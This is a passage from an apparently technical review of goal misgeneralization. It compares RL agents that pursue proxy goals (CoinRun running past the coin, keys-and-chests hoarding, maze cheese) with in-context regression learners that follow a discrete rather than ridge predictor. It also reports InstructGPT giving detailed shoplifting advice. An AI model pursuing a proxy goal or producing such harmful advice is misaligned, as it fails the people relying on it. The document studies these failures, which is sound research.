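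The point applies at least as well to regression. The optimal predictor is a posterior mean, which by definition conditions on the observations. A network that came close to the optimum without adjusting to its examples would be much more surprising than one that adjusted to them.

Others replied that one group had gone further than this, testing whether its agents planned ahead with a model of the environment and reporting evidence that they did. It is also hard to see how an agent could quickly find its way out of an unfamiliar maze without something like a search. The critic answered that if "search" is defined loosely enough to cover every system that learns quickly, then any generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and finding one is not informative.

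Inspecting a network's weights can partly settle questions that its behaviour can't. Von Oswald and colleagues found the arithmetic of a gradient step in the weights of their single-layer networks, so the claim that these networks perform gradient descent doesn't rest on improving predictions alone. But the same arithmetic is also a sum of past targets, each weighted by how well its input matches the new one. That sum can reasonably be described as conditioning on observations, and inspecting the weights doesn't show which description is better.

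### Agents and devices

Goal misgeneralization requires a way to tell from behaviour whether a system is pursuing a goal, but it doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. Langosco and colleagues take their method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that people can explain a system either mechanically or by its beliefs and goals. Orseau and colleagues turn this distinction into a calculation. They describe a device by its output for each input and an agent by the function it optimizes. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is a device or an agent, based only on its behaviour.

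For a record of behaviour τ, Langosco and colleagues calculate

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · prior(d)

where R runs over possible reward functions and d over possible fixed policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is, on average, higher than p_device. They checked this in a small grid world in which each possible goal was a single square. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location came out as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. A policy that had memorized one route, and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, came out as an agent with a probability of only 0.07.

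Whether the agent or the device explanation of a regression learner comes out ahead can depend almost entirely on the priors. Suppose that a network's predictions match the discrete predictor. One analyst considers two objectives equally likely: accuracy on the listed tasks and accuracy on the intended tasks. For the device explanation, the analyst spreads the prior evenly over 1,000 input-output rules, including the discrete predictor's formula. If no other objective or rule fits the predictions, the agent explanation is ahead by 1/2 to 1/1,000, or 500 to 1. A colleague looking at the same predictions considers only the discrete and ridge formulas as devices but allows 1,000 objectives, which puts the device explanation ahead by 500 to 1.

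Choosing between describing a system as an agent or as a device is easier in a grid world, because naming a goal square is much simpler than listing a move for every position. In regression, the formula for the device is already short, and an objective adds little to it. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

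A thermostat presents the same problem. "Turn the heating on below 20 degrees" describes everything it does, and "keep the room at 20 degrees" adds no predictions. With priors that favour simple input-output rules, the thermostat would be classed as a device, and the regression learner probably would be too. With a short list of objectives and a very long list of devices, both could be classed as agents. A table of random outputs would be classed as a device unless the objectives included "produce this table". So the comparison can exclude arbitrary functions only through the choice of priors.

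### Capability as quick tuning

Shah and colleagues also need to separate goals from capabilities, so they offer a provisional definition of capability. A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning might mean finding a better prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data.

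This is easy to apply to regression. An experimenter could take a network that follows the discrete predictor, train it briefly on intended tasks, and count the steps until it nearly matches the ridge predictor. If a fresh network needed many more steps, the first network would count as capable of the intended task, and its failure on new tasks would not be simply a lack of ability.

The result could depend on how the network computes its predictions. The two networks described earlier match the discrete predictor by different methods. One adds up x times y, so it already has the numerator of the ridge formula, Σxy / (Σx² + 0.25). The other stores the two tasks and has less to reuse. They could therefore differ in capability under this definition.

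The definition may be fairly easy to meet, however. Almost any regression training would teach a network something useful, such as how to pair each x with its y, and the definition has no threshold for how much faster than starting over counts as quick. A thermostat easily qualifies, because turning a dial is much faster than building a new thermostat, but a large table of unrelated outputs doesn't, because someone would have to rewrite every entry.

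The test excludes some functions, but only because they lack capability. Passing it doesn't establish that a system has a goal. By the loose standard of Shah and colleagues' Gopher example, a thermostat certainly has a goal, and so does a regression learner that always answers as if the task were on its list.

### Goals as utility functions

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. They define an agent as a map from changes in conditions to policies, or ways of acting. An agent is robustly capable if all these policies are optimal. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents in the usual sense, so a regression learner isn't excluded merely because it only makes predictions.

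On this definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is robustly capable with respect to the training objective, U, on the training distributions, but on the new distributions it performs very badly by U and is robustly capable with respect to some other objective, Ũ.

The discrete predictor seems to qualify. It is optimal for squared error on the training tasks and can do very badly on new ones. It is also optimal under all conditions for the objective

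Ũ = −(prediction − discrete prediction)²

But the same trick works for any function, because any fixed rule f is optimal for the objective "stay as close as possible to the output of f". Network B in the earlier example, whose prediction of −0.4 matched neither reference rule, would be perfectly capable under the objective of matching its own output. If it had also been optimal in training, its breakdown would count as goal misgeneralization. So would the failure of a thermostat that works perfectly in ordinary rooms but badly in a greenhouse. Friedl and colleagues intend the second condition to rule out mere capability failures, but it can't do this if Ũ can be anything.

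The condition on training causes a different problem. A trained transformer with frozen weights applies one function to every input, so its policy never changes. With Gaussian noise and a finite list of tasks, the discrete predictor is essentially the only function that is optimal in training. A network that meets the condition exactly must therefore fail on the intended tasks, where the ridge predictor is optimal. A real network only approximates the optimum, so strictly speaking it doesn't meet the condition.

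Friedl and colleagues have more adaptable systems in mind. In one of their examples, an AI that reports the weather learns that its wind gauge has jammed and stops relying on the readings. A regression learner gets no warning that its tasks now come from a different distribution. It has only the examples, and the discrete predictor makes predictions from them as if the old list of tasks were still complete.

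This suggests that the discrete predictor has a false belief rather than a wrong goal. Both it and the ridge predictor minimize expected squared error, and they differ only in which tasks they treat as possible. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who ignores his linesmen's accurate reports because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. They attribute his bad calls to a lack of capability, because his beliefs about the world are wrong. By the same reasoning, a learner that treats w = 1 and w = −1 as the only possible tasks has a capability problem, even if it looks competent.

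## What the reinforcement-learning demonstrations show

The main argument for studying goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, where agents act step by step and learn from reward, is that an agent's actions can show skill even when it is heading to the wrong place. An agent in a video game might jump over a pit and dodge a monster on the way, which it would also have to do to reach the right place. A regression learner gives researchers less to judge, because each prediction is only a number, and wrong predictions may come from a false assumption about which tasks exist.

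Langosco and colleagues propose separating an agent's grasp of its environment from the reward it pursues by moving the reward and leaving the rules of movement unchanged. If the agent gets around as well as before but stops earning reward, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. This separation is harder in supervised learning, and they give adversarial examples as an illustration. These are inputs with small changes that fool a classifier, and researchers disagree over whether the classifier is malfunctioning or competently using patterns that people don't notice.

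Acting over time also lets an agent create the conditions in which it fails. Shah and colleagues built a grid world where an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always helped, whether the goal was to chop sustainably or as fast as possible. Once it was good enough, it cleared nearly all the trees, although nobody had changed the environment. Its reward then stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. A regression learner can't fail this way, because its predictions don't affect the next example.

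### CoinRun, mazes, and keys and chests

The main experiments by Langosco and colleagues adapt games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. This variety kept them from succeeding by memorizing routes, but in each game some important feature stayed the same.

In CoinRun, only the coin earns reward, and during training it was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it but still dodged enemies and obstacles.

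The first maze experiment has the same structure. A mouse was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was then placed at random, the mouse still went to the corner. In a second maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line whose position changed from level to level, so the agent could not rely on location. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102, not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

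Keys and chests differs from these games because the proxy is a means to the intended goal. The agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

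An agent that wants the coin but wrongly expects to find it on the right would behave much like one that just wants to go right, so it is hard here too to tell a false belief from a wrong goal. The coin is in plain view on the screen, which counts against the false belief. Keys and chests is a better example of a wrong goal, because the chests' locations are not hidden or misleading and the agent has shown that it knows how to open them.

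### How much variety prevents the failure

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. In the maze, they let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in the upper right, and enlarged the region from 1 to 16 squares on a side. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

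Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. They got the same failure when the coin was always at the end. When it could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agents learned to find coins everywhere. A little variety was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze, and the experiments don't explain the difference. Randomizing levels does not always prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found it in grid worlds after standard training on randomized levels, but found less of it with minimax-regret training.

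Training can also lack variety because its episodes are too short. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and so got fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes contained the information needed to learn the right goal, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields scored well enough in those episodes that training didn't correct it.

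### Why an agent learns the proxy

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in a new environment, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common in realistic problems, but which objective the agent learns also depends on inductive bias. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that provide more frequent successes. Keys are an example of the second kind, because the agent has to pick one up before it can open any chest.

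They also looked for the source of the error inside the CoinRun agent. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

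The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. So the designer wanted the coin, the critic gave the highest value to being next to the wall, and the actor moved right. This also weakens the idea that the agent merely had a false belief about where the coin was, because an agent that expected the coin at the wall would have had some reason to stop and look for it.

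### A language model that asks needless questions

Shah and colleagues wanted each of their examples to show a system that behaves badly in a new setting, visibly keeps its skills there, and achieves some non-trivial goal almost perfectly. The Gopher case meets these conditions without reinforcement learning. Gopher was given ten worked examples, each a dialogue between a user and a computer about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as q + f.

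The researchers tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the values it needed and then answered, so it had learned something more flexible than "ask two questions". It typically asked a needless question only when there were no unknowns, even though the prompt described the intended behaviour, which was to give the value of the expression once it knew all the variables.

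This case resembles both kinds of experiment. As in the games, the system acts over several turns and has skills that would serve either goal, in this case asking questions and doing arithmetic. As in regression, it learns the task from examples in its input. The ten dialogues correspond to the training levels in CoinRun, and they too have a feature that never varies.

The reinforcement-learning demonstrations are closer to a regression prompt whose examples leave the answer open than to the list of training tasks, which shapes the model's weights before it receives any test input. For example, if the inputs are two-dimensional and the prompt contains (1, 1) → 2 and (2, 2) → 4, the weight vectors (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly but predict 2, 1 and 0 for the new input (1, 0). The ridge predictor, with a noise variance of 0.25, gives 0.98, while a discrete predictor with (2, 0)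 as the only good fit on its list gives 2. Their predictions differ because they assume different distributions of tasks.

Gopher's behavior must have a similar explanation, but nobody can write down the distribution of tasks in the text it learned from. So it is hard to say whether the needless question was a mistake by the standard of Gopher's training, which was to predict text. All ten dialogues continue with a question, so another question may have been the best prediction Gopher could make, even though the user wanted something else.

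Shah and colleagues are less sure about their other language-model case. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps it had seen mostly harmless questions in fine-tuning, for which giving an informative answer also meets the intended goal. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have approved of the shoplifting advice, the training signal was at fault and this was not goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent. In a game, by contrast, researchers can check the reward by reading the code.

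### Colour, shape and random seeds

The agents' preference for the yellow gem in Langosco and colleagues' second maze seems to show that they care more about colour than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) traces part of this result to how the agents receive images. The game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels on a side before passing it to the network. In a sample of levels, this erased the line completely in about half and the gem in only about a fifth. Many of the agents' apparent choices of colour over shape were therefore made when they could not see the line.

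The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects stay visible. Training an agent there took about 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the training levels. They measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach either object. Trained agents averaged 4 steps, compared with 96 for random agents.

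Most of these agents stayed capable and strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the alternative was a green line, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The same training procedure thus produced competent agents, some of which seemed to follow colour and others shape.

This is probably because the network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Pure yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem but not a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it can detect both, and if it picks the line, it appears to choose by shape.

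A regression across agents supports this account. The strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Something else must also be involved, because agents trained to reach a red line, which is visible in only one channel, split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had no explanation for this split.

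Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is about 1 in 500, a researcher would have to train roughly 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold for the same model retrained with a new seed. This warning matters more for claims about which of two visual features an agent prefers than for CoinRun, where the failure has recurred in several seeds and in independent replications.

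More recent work has partly reversed the finding about colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, some in two stages with a different target in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. In their mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did.

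The experiments also tested whether each agent's choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Each object gets a score, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent picks one object over the other. For example, an object with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being picked. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in about 90% of the rest. Training had not required this consistency, because agents trained with only one object never had to choose. Agents trained in two stages also kept some attraction to the features of their first target, so the latest reward alone does not determine what an agent pursues.

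Brown and Young then fitted a simple model of how training changes the value of each feature. They used only the agents trained in one stage, and the model successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But they trained each agent with a single seed, so their data can't show how much these preferences would change if the agents were retrained.

### Naming the goal

Other researchers had proposed the corner maze and the keys-and-chests game before these experiments, with the likely proxies in mind, so not all of the names for the misgeneralized goals were chosen in hindsight. Still, agents in these experiments have repeatedly done something that those names don't quite describe.

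CoinRun remains the standard illustration of goal misgeneralization. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the agent ignored the coin and went to where the coin had been in training. Others describe its goal as reaching the end of the level. Both descriptions fit ordinary levels, but when the agent can pass through the wall at the end, it goes straight past that point, so "move right" fits better. Langosco and colleagues had also considered that the agent might be attracted to tall walls, but their test favoured moving right. They say that for their purposes it is enough that some plausible proxy exists.

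An agent that ignores the coin will still often bump into it, so "ignoring the coin" has to be interpreted with care. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with random coin positions, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that always moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They were promoting their company's remedy, but Shah and colleagues had a similar result, with their agent scoring about as well when the coin was invisible.

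A simple description of the agent's goal fails more clearly in the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the upper right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese branches off from the path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" is usually wrong in these mazes. Using three measures of distance raised the accuracy of predicting the agent's choice to 82.4%. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even if the path was the same length.

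Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. One could equally call this a single goal with a complicated description. But a researcher who keeps adding conditions can find a goal to fit any behaviour. To show how many goals can fit the same behaviour, Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns a customer's taste in flights from two past bookings. Many preferences would explain both bookings, including a liking for expensive night flights, which the customer would hate.

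Looking inside the network can narrow the range. Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer track the position of the cheese. When they replaced these channels' activity with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the agent to a chosen place by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values. This resembles the redirectable objective that critics could not find in a linear attention layer, although it doesn't show that the agent searches through plans.

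The CoinRun agent may have no such representation of the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask a better-trained agent for help when it was unsure of its next move. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin earlier.

A second network was then trained to decide when to call for help. A version that received the screen image called for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. A version that received only the agent's internal features called for help in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, apparently because it had learned to ask for help near ledges instead.

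If the agent's features leave out the coin, the agent fails to detect it rather than seeing it and choosing something else. The standard example of a wrong goal would then look partly like a failure of perception, which would revive the suspicion that the agent has a false belief about where the reward is. But the evidence that the features omit the coin is indirect, and the coin occasionally stood out when Langosco and colleagues mapped which pixels influenced the critic. The agent might also learn to detect coins after brief retraining, which would make it capable of the intended task by Shah and colleagues' definition.

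Researchers also lack a formula for the best way to play these games, so they judge skill by rougher measures, such as whether the agent survives and reaches the end. Even an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins can be a poor standard. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, the networks that switched between this expert and the misgeneralizing agent did much better than the expert alone.

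The demonstrations also don't measure how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is an exception, because other researchers had built it to study how agents learn from each other.

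## Whether a failing regression learner follows another rule or breaks down

A regression learner's failure on new tasks resembles goal misgeneralization only if one coherent alternative predictor accounts for its wrong answers. Otherwise, it is a capability failure. Experimenters can always find a formula that fits the outputs after the fact, so they should specify the alternative before looking at the failures. The alternative must also use the examples skilfully, because a network that answered every new prompt with zero would follow a simple rule but would no longer be doing regression.

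A candidate rule is easier to reject than to confirm. If a network and the rule have different average errors on the same prompts, their predictions must differ on at least some of them. But equal errors don't show that the predictions match. If both have a mean squared error of 1 against the true function, the mean squared difference between their predictions could be anything from 0 to 4.

### Too few training tasks

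The experiments by Raventós and colleagues come closest to passing this test. They varied the number of training tasks, M, while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed, in the setup described earlier (8 dimensions, 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25).

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the larger of the two transformers did almost as well as the discrete predictor on those tasks, but much worse than ridge regression on new ones. To show how it failed, further tests used mixtures of the weight vectors from two training tasks, ranging from all of one to all of the other. With 32 training tasks, the transformer's error matched the discrete predictor's across the whole range. Near the middle, far from both training tasks, ridge regression did much better than both the transformer and the discrete predictor.

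The network's error matched the discrete predictor's at every mixture. This is good evidence that the network was following the discrete rule, because a network that had broken down would have had no particular reason to match. It isn't conclusive, because it compares errors and not predictions. Raventós and colleagues also measured the distance between predictions. Their clearest finding about it is that more data brings such networks closer to the discrete predictor, but this concerns sequences from the training tasks.

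With more than 64 training tasks, the network behaved less like the discrete predictor and more like ridge regression. It did much better than the discrete predictor on new tasks, but no longer reached the lowest possible error on the training tasks. With 1,024 training tasks, its error on the middle mixtures was between those of the discrete predictor and ridge regression. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression on those mixtures, although the discrete predictor for the same training tasks still did much worse.

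It is unclear what rule the networks in the middle range follow. Raventós and colleagues found that the networks did better than the smoothed discrete predictor, even when it used the amount of smoothing that worked best on new tasks. No named rule therefore explains the networks' remaining errors, which could come from a coherent compromise or from an imperfect version of ridge regression.

### The threshold

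More training data reveals a sharper division between the two rules, although the change from one to the other looks gradual when every network gets the same amount. Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences in each training step, without adding any tasks. The extra data made networks trained on 2^10 to 2^14 tasks less like ridge regression, and those trained on 2^15 or more tasks more like it. The threshold is therefore between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same result.

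This is surprising, because more sequences per task give the network more information about which tasks are on the list. At 32,768 tasks, the standard run already had about 3,900 sequences for each one. The networks moved away from the discrete predictor even though it would have had a lower training loss. Extrapolating from finite runs, Raventós and colleagues infer that the gradual change would become an abrupt switch at the threshold if data per task were unlimited.

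To check whether networks above the threshold just needed more time to specialize, the researchers trained their smaller, four-layer transformer for four times as long. Its threshold stayed between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. With fewer tasks, the network first approached ridge regression and then turned away from it, and this turning point came later as the number of tasks, M, grew. Up to 2^10 tasks, the time to the turning point was roughly proportional to M^0.47, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled it. Beyond 2^10 tasks, this relationship no longer held, and the networks kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

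The weights also suggest two distinct solutions. If two sets of weights implement much the same solution, the loss often doesn't rise along a straight line between them. Raventós and colleagues found no rise between networks trained on long lists of tasks and networks trained on an unlimited supply, but they found a steep rise between networks trained on fewer than 2^13 tasks and those trained on an unlimited supply.

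Several other settings moved the threshold:

- Stronger weight decay lowered it, so networks learned the intended rule from fewer tasks, though their predictions became less accurate.
- Adding layers to the smaller transformer raised it, as did widening its internal vectors. Widening the larger transformer had no effect.
- Doubling the number of dimensions from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled it each time.

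The effect of size makes sense if a network needs spare capacity to store a list of tasks. Within this range, a larger network may follow the discrete predictor while a smaller one trained on the same list follows ridge regression.

### From one rule to the other during training

Some networks that ended up with the discrete rule had earlier come close to the intended one. Panwar and colleagues noticed in 2024 that error on new tasks could fall and then rise again during training. Carroll and colleagues studied this in two-layer transformers, again with 8 dimensions and 16 examples but with a noise variance of 0.125.

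| Training tasks | Course of training | Final behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Directly to the discrete predictor | Discrete |
| 6 or 8 | A slight detour towards ridge | Discrete |
| 16 to 128 | Close to ridge, then away from it | Discrete |
| 182 or 256 | Close to ridge, then partly away | In between |
| 362 or more | Directly to ridge | Ridge |

Their network had fewer layers and a far lower threshold than either of the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained. The difference in layers may partly explain the lower threshold, but the noise and other training settings also differed.

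The middle row is the most interesting for goal misgeneralization. A network with 64 training tasks would at some point handle new tasks nearly as well as ridge regression, and further training on correct data would then make it worse at them. An experimenter who watched only the training loss would miss this, because the discrete predictor does better on the training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They borrow a result from Bayesian statistics about which of two solutions is more probable after n data points. Each solution has a score, and the lower score wins:

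score = n · loss + λ · log n

Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which roughly counts the parameters that a solution uses. A solution has a low λ if many small changes to the weights hardly affect its loss. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with log n, so a simple but less accurate solution can be favored when n is small but not when n is large.

Suppose, for illustration, that the discrete solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the ridge solution but a λ 20 higher. The ridge solution is then favored until n reaches about 20,000, or about 43,000 if the difference in loss is only 0.005. A longer list of tasks postpones the switch to the discrete solution by shrinking the difference in loss, because the discrete predictor approaches ridge regression as the list grows. It should also postpone the switch by raising the λ of the discrete solution, which has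 more tasks to store.

The measurements partly support this. The estimated λ of networks that followed the discrete predictor rose with the number of tasks, and it overtook that of the ridge networks at about the list length where the detour began. But beyond 32 tasks it stopped rising, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned only part of the discrete predictor. The theory also predicts that every network will eventually abandon ridge regression, but those above the threshold never did. The researchers give limited capacity, too little training, and a difference between gradient-based training and Bayesian inference as possible reasons, but don't settle on one.

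The main weakness in the evidence for the coherent-alternative test is that the researchers compared the networks with the two predictors mostly on sequences from a task that was on every training list. They say it isn't clear that the networks match either predictor on all inputs, and the two main directions in their analysis captured only 27.5% of the variation in the networks' predictions. On new tasks, the evidence is again that a network's error rises to the level of the discrete predictor's. The discrete rule is therefore the best available explanation of these failures, but a direct comparison of predictions on new tasks would be stronger evidence.

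### Inputs outside the training subspace

Changing the inputs instead of the tasks led to a different kind of failure. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a twelve-layer transformer on noise-free regression with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. The weight vectors came from the full 20-dimensional space, but every training input lay in a randomly chosen 10-dimensional subspace. They then tested the network on inputs from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to that subspace and from the full space.

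Ordinary least squares still works after this change, since it needs about as many examples as the inputs have dimensions, whichever directions the inputs point in. The transformer did well inside the training subspace but had large errors outside it. When Hill and colleagues blended the two kinds of input in varying proportions, the error grew steadily with the share from outside the subspace.

One obvious coherent rule the network could follow is least squares using only the 10 familiar dimensions. It would ignore the unfamiliar part of each input and fit the targets as well as it could with the rest. For inputs entirely outside the training subspace, the familiar part is zero, so the network would always predict zero, with an average squared error of 10. Hill and colleagues calculated this rule's errors on the blended inputs. The transformer's errors were different, which is enough to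 show that it was not following this rule.

For each prompt, they also collected the network's final internal vectors at every input position and found the directions in which these vectors varied most. The two main directions were nearly the same across prompts like those in training, but changed from prompt to prompt when the prompts were outside the training subspace.

The measurement uses a reference region that should contain 95% of training-like prompts, based on how closely a prompt's two main directions match the usual ones. On average, 94% of new training-like prompts fell inside the region, compared with 19% of prompts from the orthogonal subspace. For a second transformer, trained on inputs from the full space, over 90% of both kinds fell inside. So the difference comes from the first transformer's training data, not from anything unusual about the orthogonal inputs.

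On training-like prompts, the two usual directions also contained about 90% of the squared length of the output layer's vector, which turns internal activity into a prediction. On orthogonal prompts, the two main directions contained only 35%. Prompts that departed further from the usual pattern tended to have larger errors. These results are what we would expect if the network had broken down. They don't rule out an unknown rule, since a network could in principle respond to an unfamiliar internal state in an orderly way, but nobody has proposed one that fits.

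Hill and colleagues also claim that transformers don't do least squares even under training conditions. On prompts with more than 20 examples, the least-squares error was several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. But without noise, least squares recovers the weights exactly, apart from rounding, so almost any approximation will look far worse on a logarithmic scale. The paper's own ridge baseline also had a much higher error than least squares. The gap is good evidence that the transformer doesn't run an exact least-squares algorithm, but it could still be approximating one.

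Another of their experiments does better on the coherent-alternative test. They trained a transformer on noisy targets and tested it on clean ones. It did about as well as ridge regression, and worse than both least squares and a transformer trained without noise. A learner that treats clean data as noisy would perform this way because it would keep shrinking its estimates unnecessarily. The failure is mild, and again only the errors are shown to match those of ridge regression, but the network kept its skills and seems to have applied a rule that suited its training.

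### When a softmax layer averages the targets

Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out a simplified version of this failure mathematically in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, using one layer of softmax attention. Every input is one of K orthogonal feature vectors, and the layer learns to find the examples whose input matches the query. If it finds any, it can copy their target.

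When the test features are at right angles to all the training features, the layer can't distinguish matching examples from the rest. It gives every feature equal attention, so it predicts the average target whatever the query is. Deng and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing. In their setup, the average squared error is 1 − 1/K, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

"Predict the average target" is a clear rule that accounts for all of the layer's wrong answers. The failure is still one of capability, because the layer no longer uses the query. A formula that fits the errors is therefore not enough to show goal misgeneralization. The discrete predictor, by contrast, still uses both the examples and the query when it fails.

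The same theory predicts that the layer can fail even on test features that lie in the plane spanned by the two training features. If the training features point east and north, a test feature pointing north-east is equally similar to both. Training has taught the layer to ignore what the training features have in common, which is all that this query contains, so the layer again attends equally to everything. The result applies only to a single layer, so it can't directly explain the behavior of the twelve-layer network that Hill and colleagues trained, but it shows how a network can lose its skill without acquiring another rule.

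### Where the optimum says nothing

The input experiment and the task experiment also differ in what Bayes-optimality predicts. The posterior mean minimizes expected loss, but only over inputs that training can produce. A predictor can do anything on inputs that have zero probability in training without affecting its training loss.

If inputs have two entries, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is always zero in training, a predictor that outputs ŵ₁x₁ and one that outputs ŵ₁x₁ + 100x₂ make the same predictions in training. If the first is optimal there, so is the second, but their outputs differ by 100x₂ when x₂ isn't zero. Many predictors that are optimal on the training data would therefore make large errors outside the training subspace, so the transformer's large errors there don't show that it isn't optimal on that data. How it behaves on such inputs depends on its architecture and the course of training.

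When the targets are noisy, any sequence from a new task could in principle have come from a task on the list, because Gaussian noise can produce any target. The discrete predictor is therefore optimal for those sequences too, and it makes a definite prediction for each one.

In practice, though, training would almost never produce such a sequence. Suppose the nearest listed weight vector is at a distance of 2 from the true one. Over 15 examples with a noise variance of 0.25, the listed vector would typically make the data about 10^52 times less probable than the true one would. A run with 128 million sequences will not include such a case, so the training loss has practically no effect on whether the network follows the discrete predictor there. If the network follows it anyway, that must be because what it learned on the listed tasks extends naturally to new ones. A match here is therefore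 more informative about inductive bias than a match on the training tasks.

A network doesn't always keep following the optimal rule on unfamiliar inputs. Hill and colleagues also multiplied all the inputs by a constant. The errors of least squares and ridge regression hardly changed, but those of transformers trained at a single scale grew rapidly as the inputs moved away from that scale. A transformer trained on three different scales did much better. At five times the training scale, an input of typical length would come up in training less than once in 10^90 draws, but its probability isn't zero. The failure at unfamiliar scales is hard to attribute to a bias toward another rule, since the optimal rule there is the same one the network approximated in training.

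### Tasks outside the training subspace

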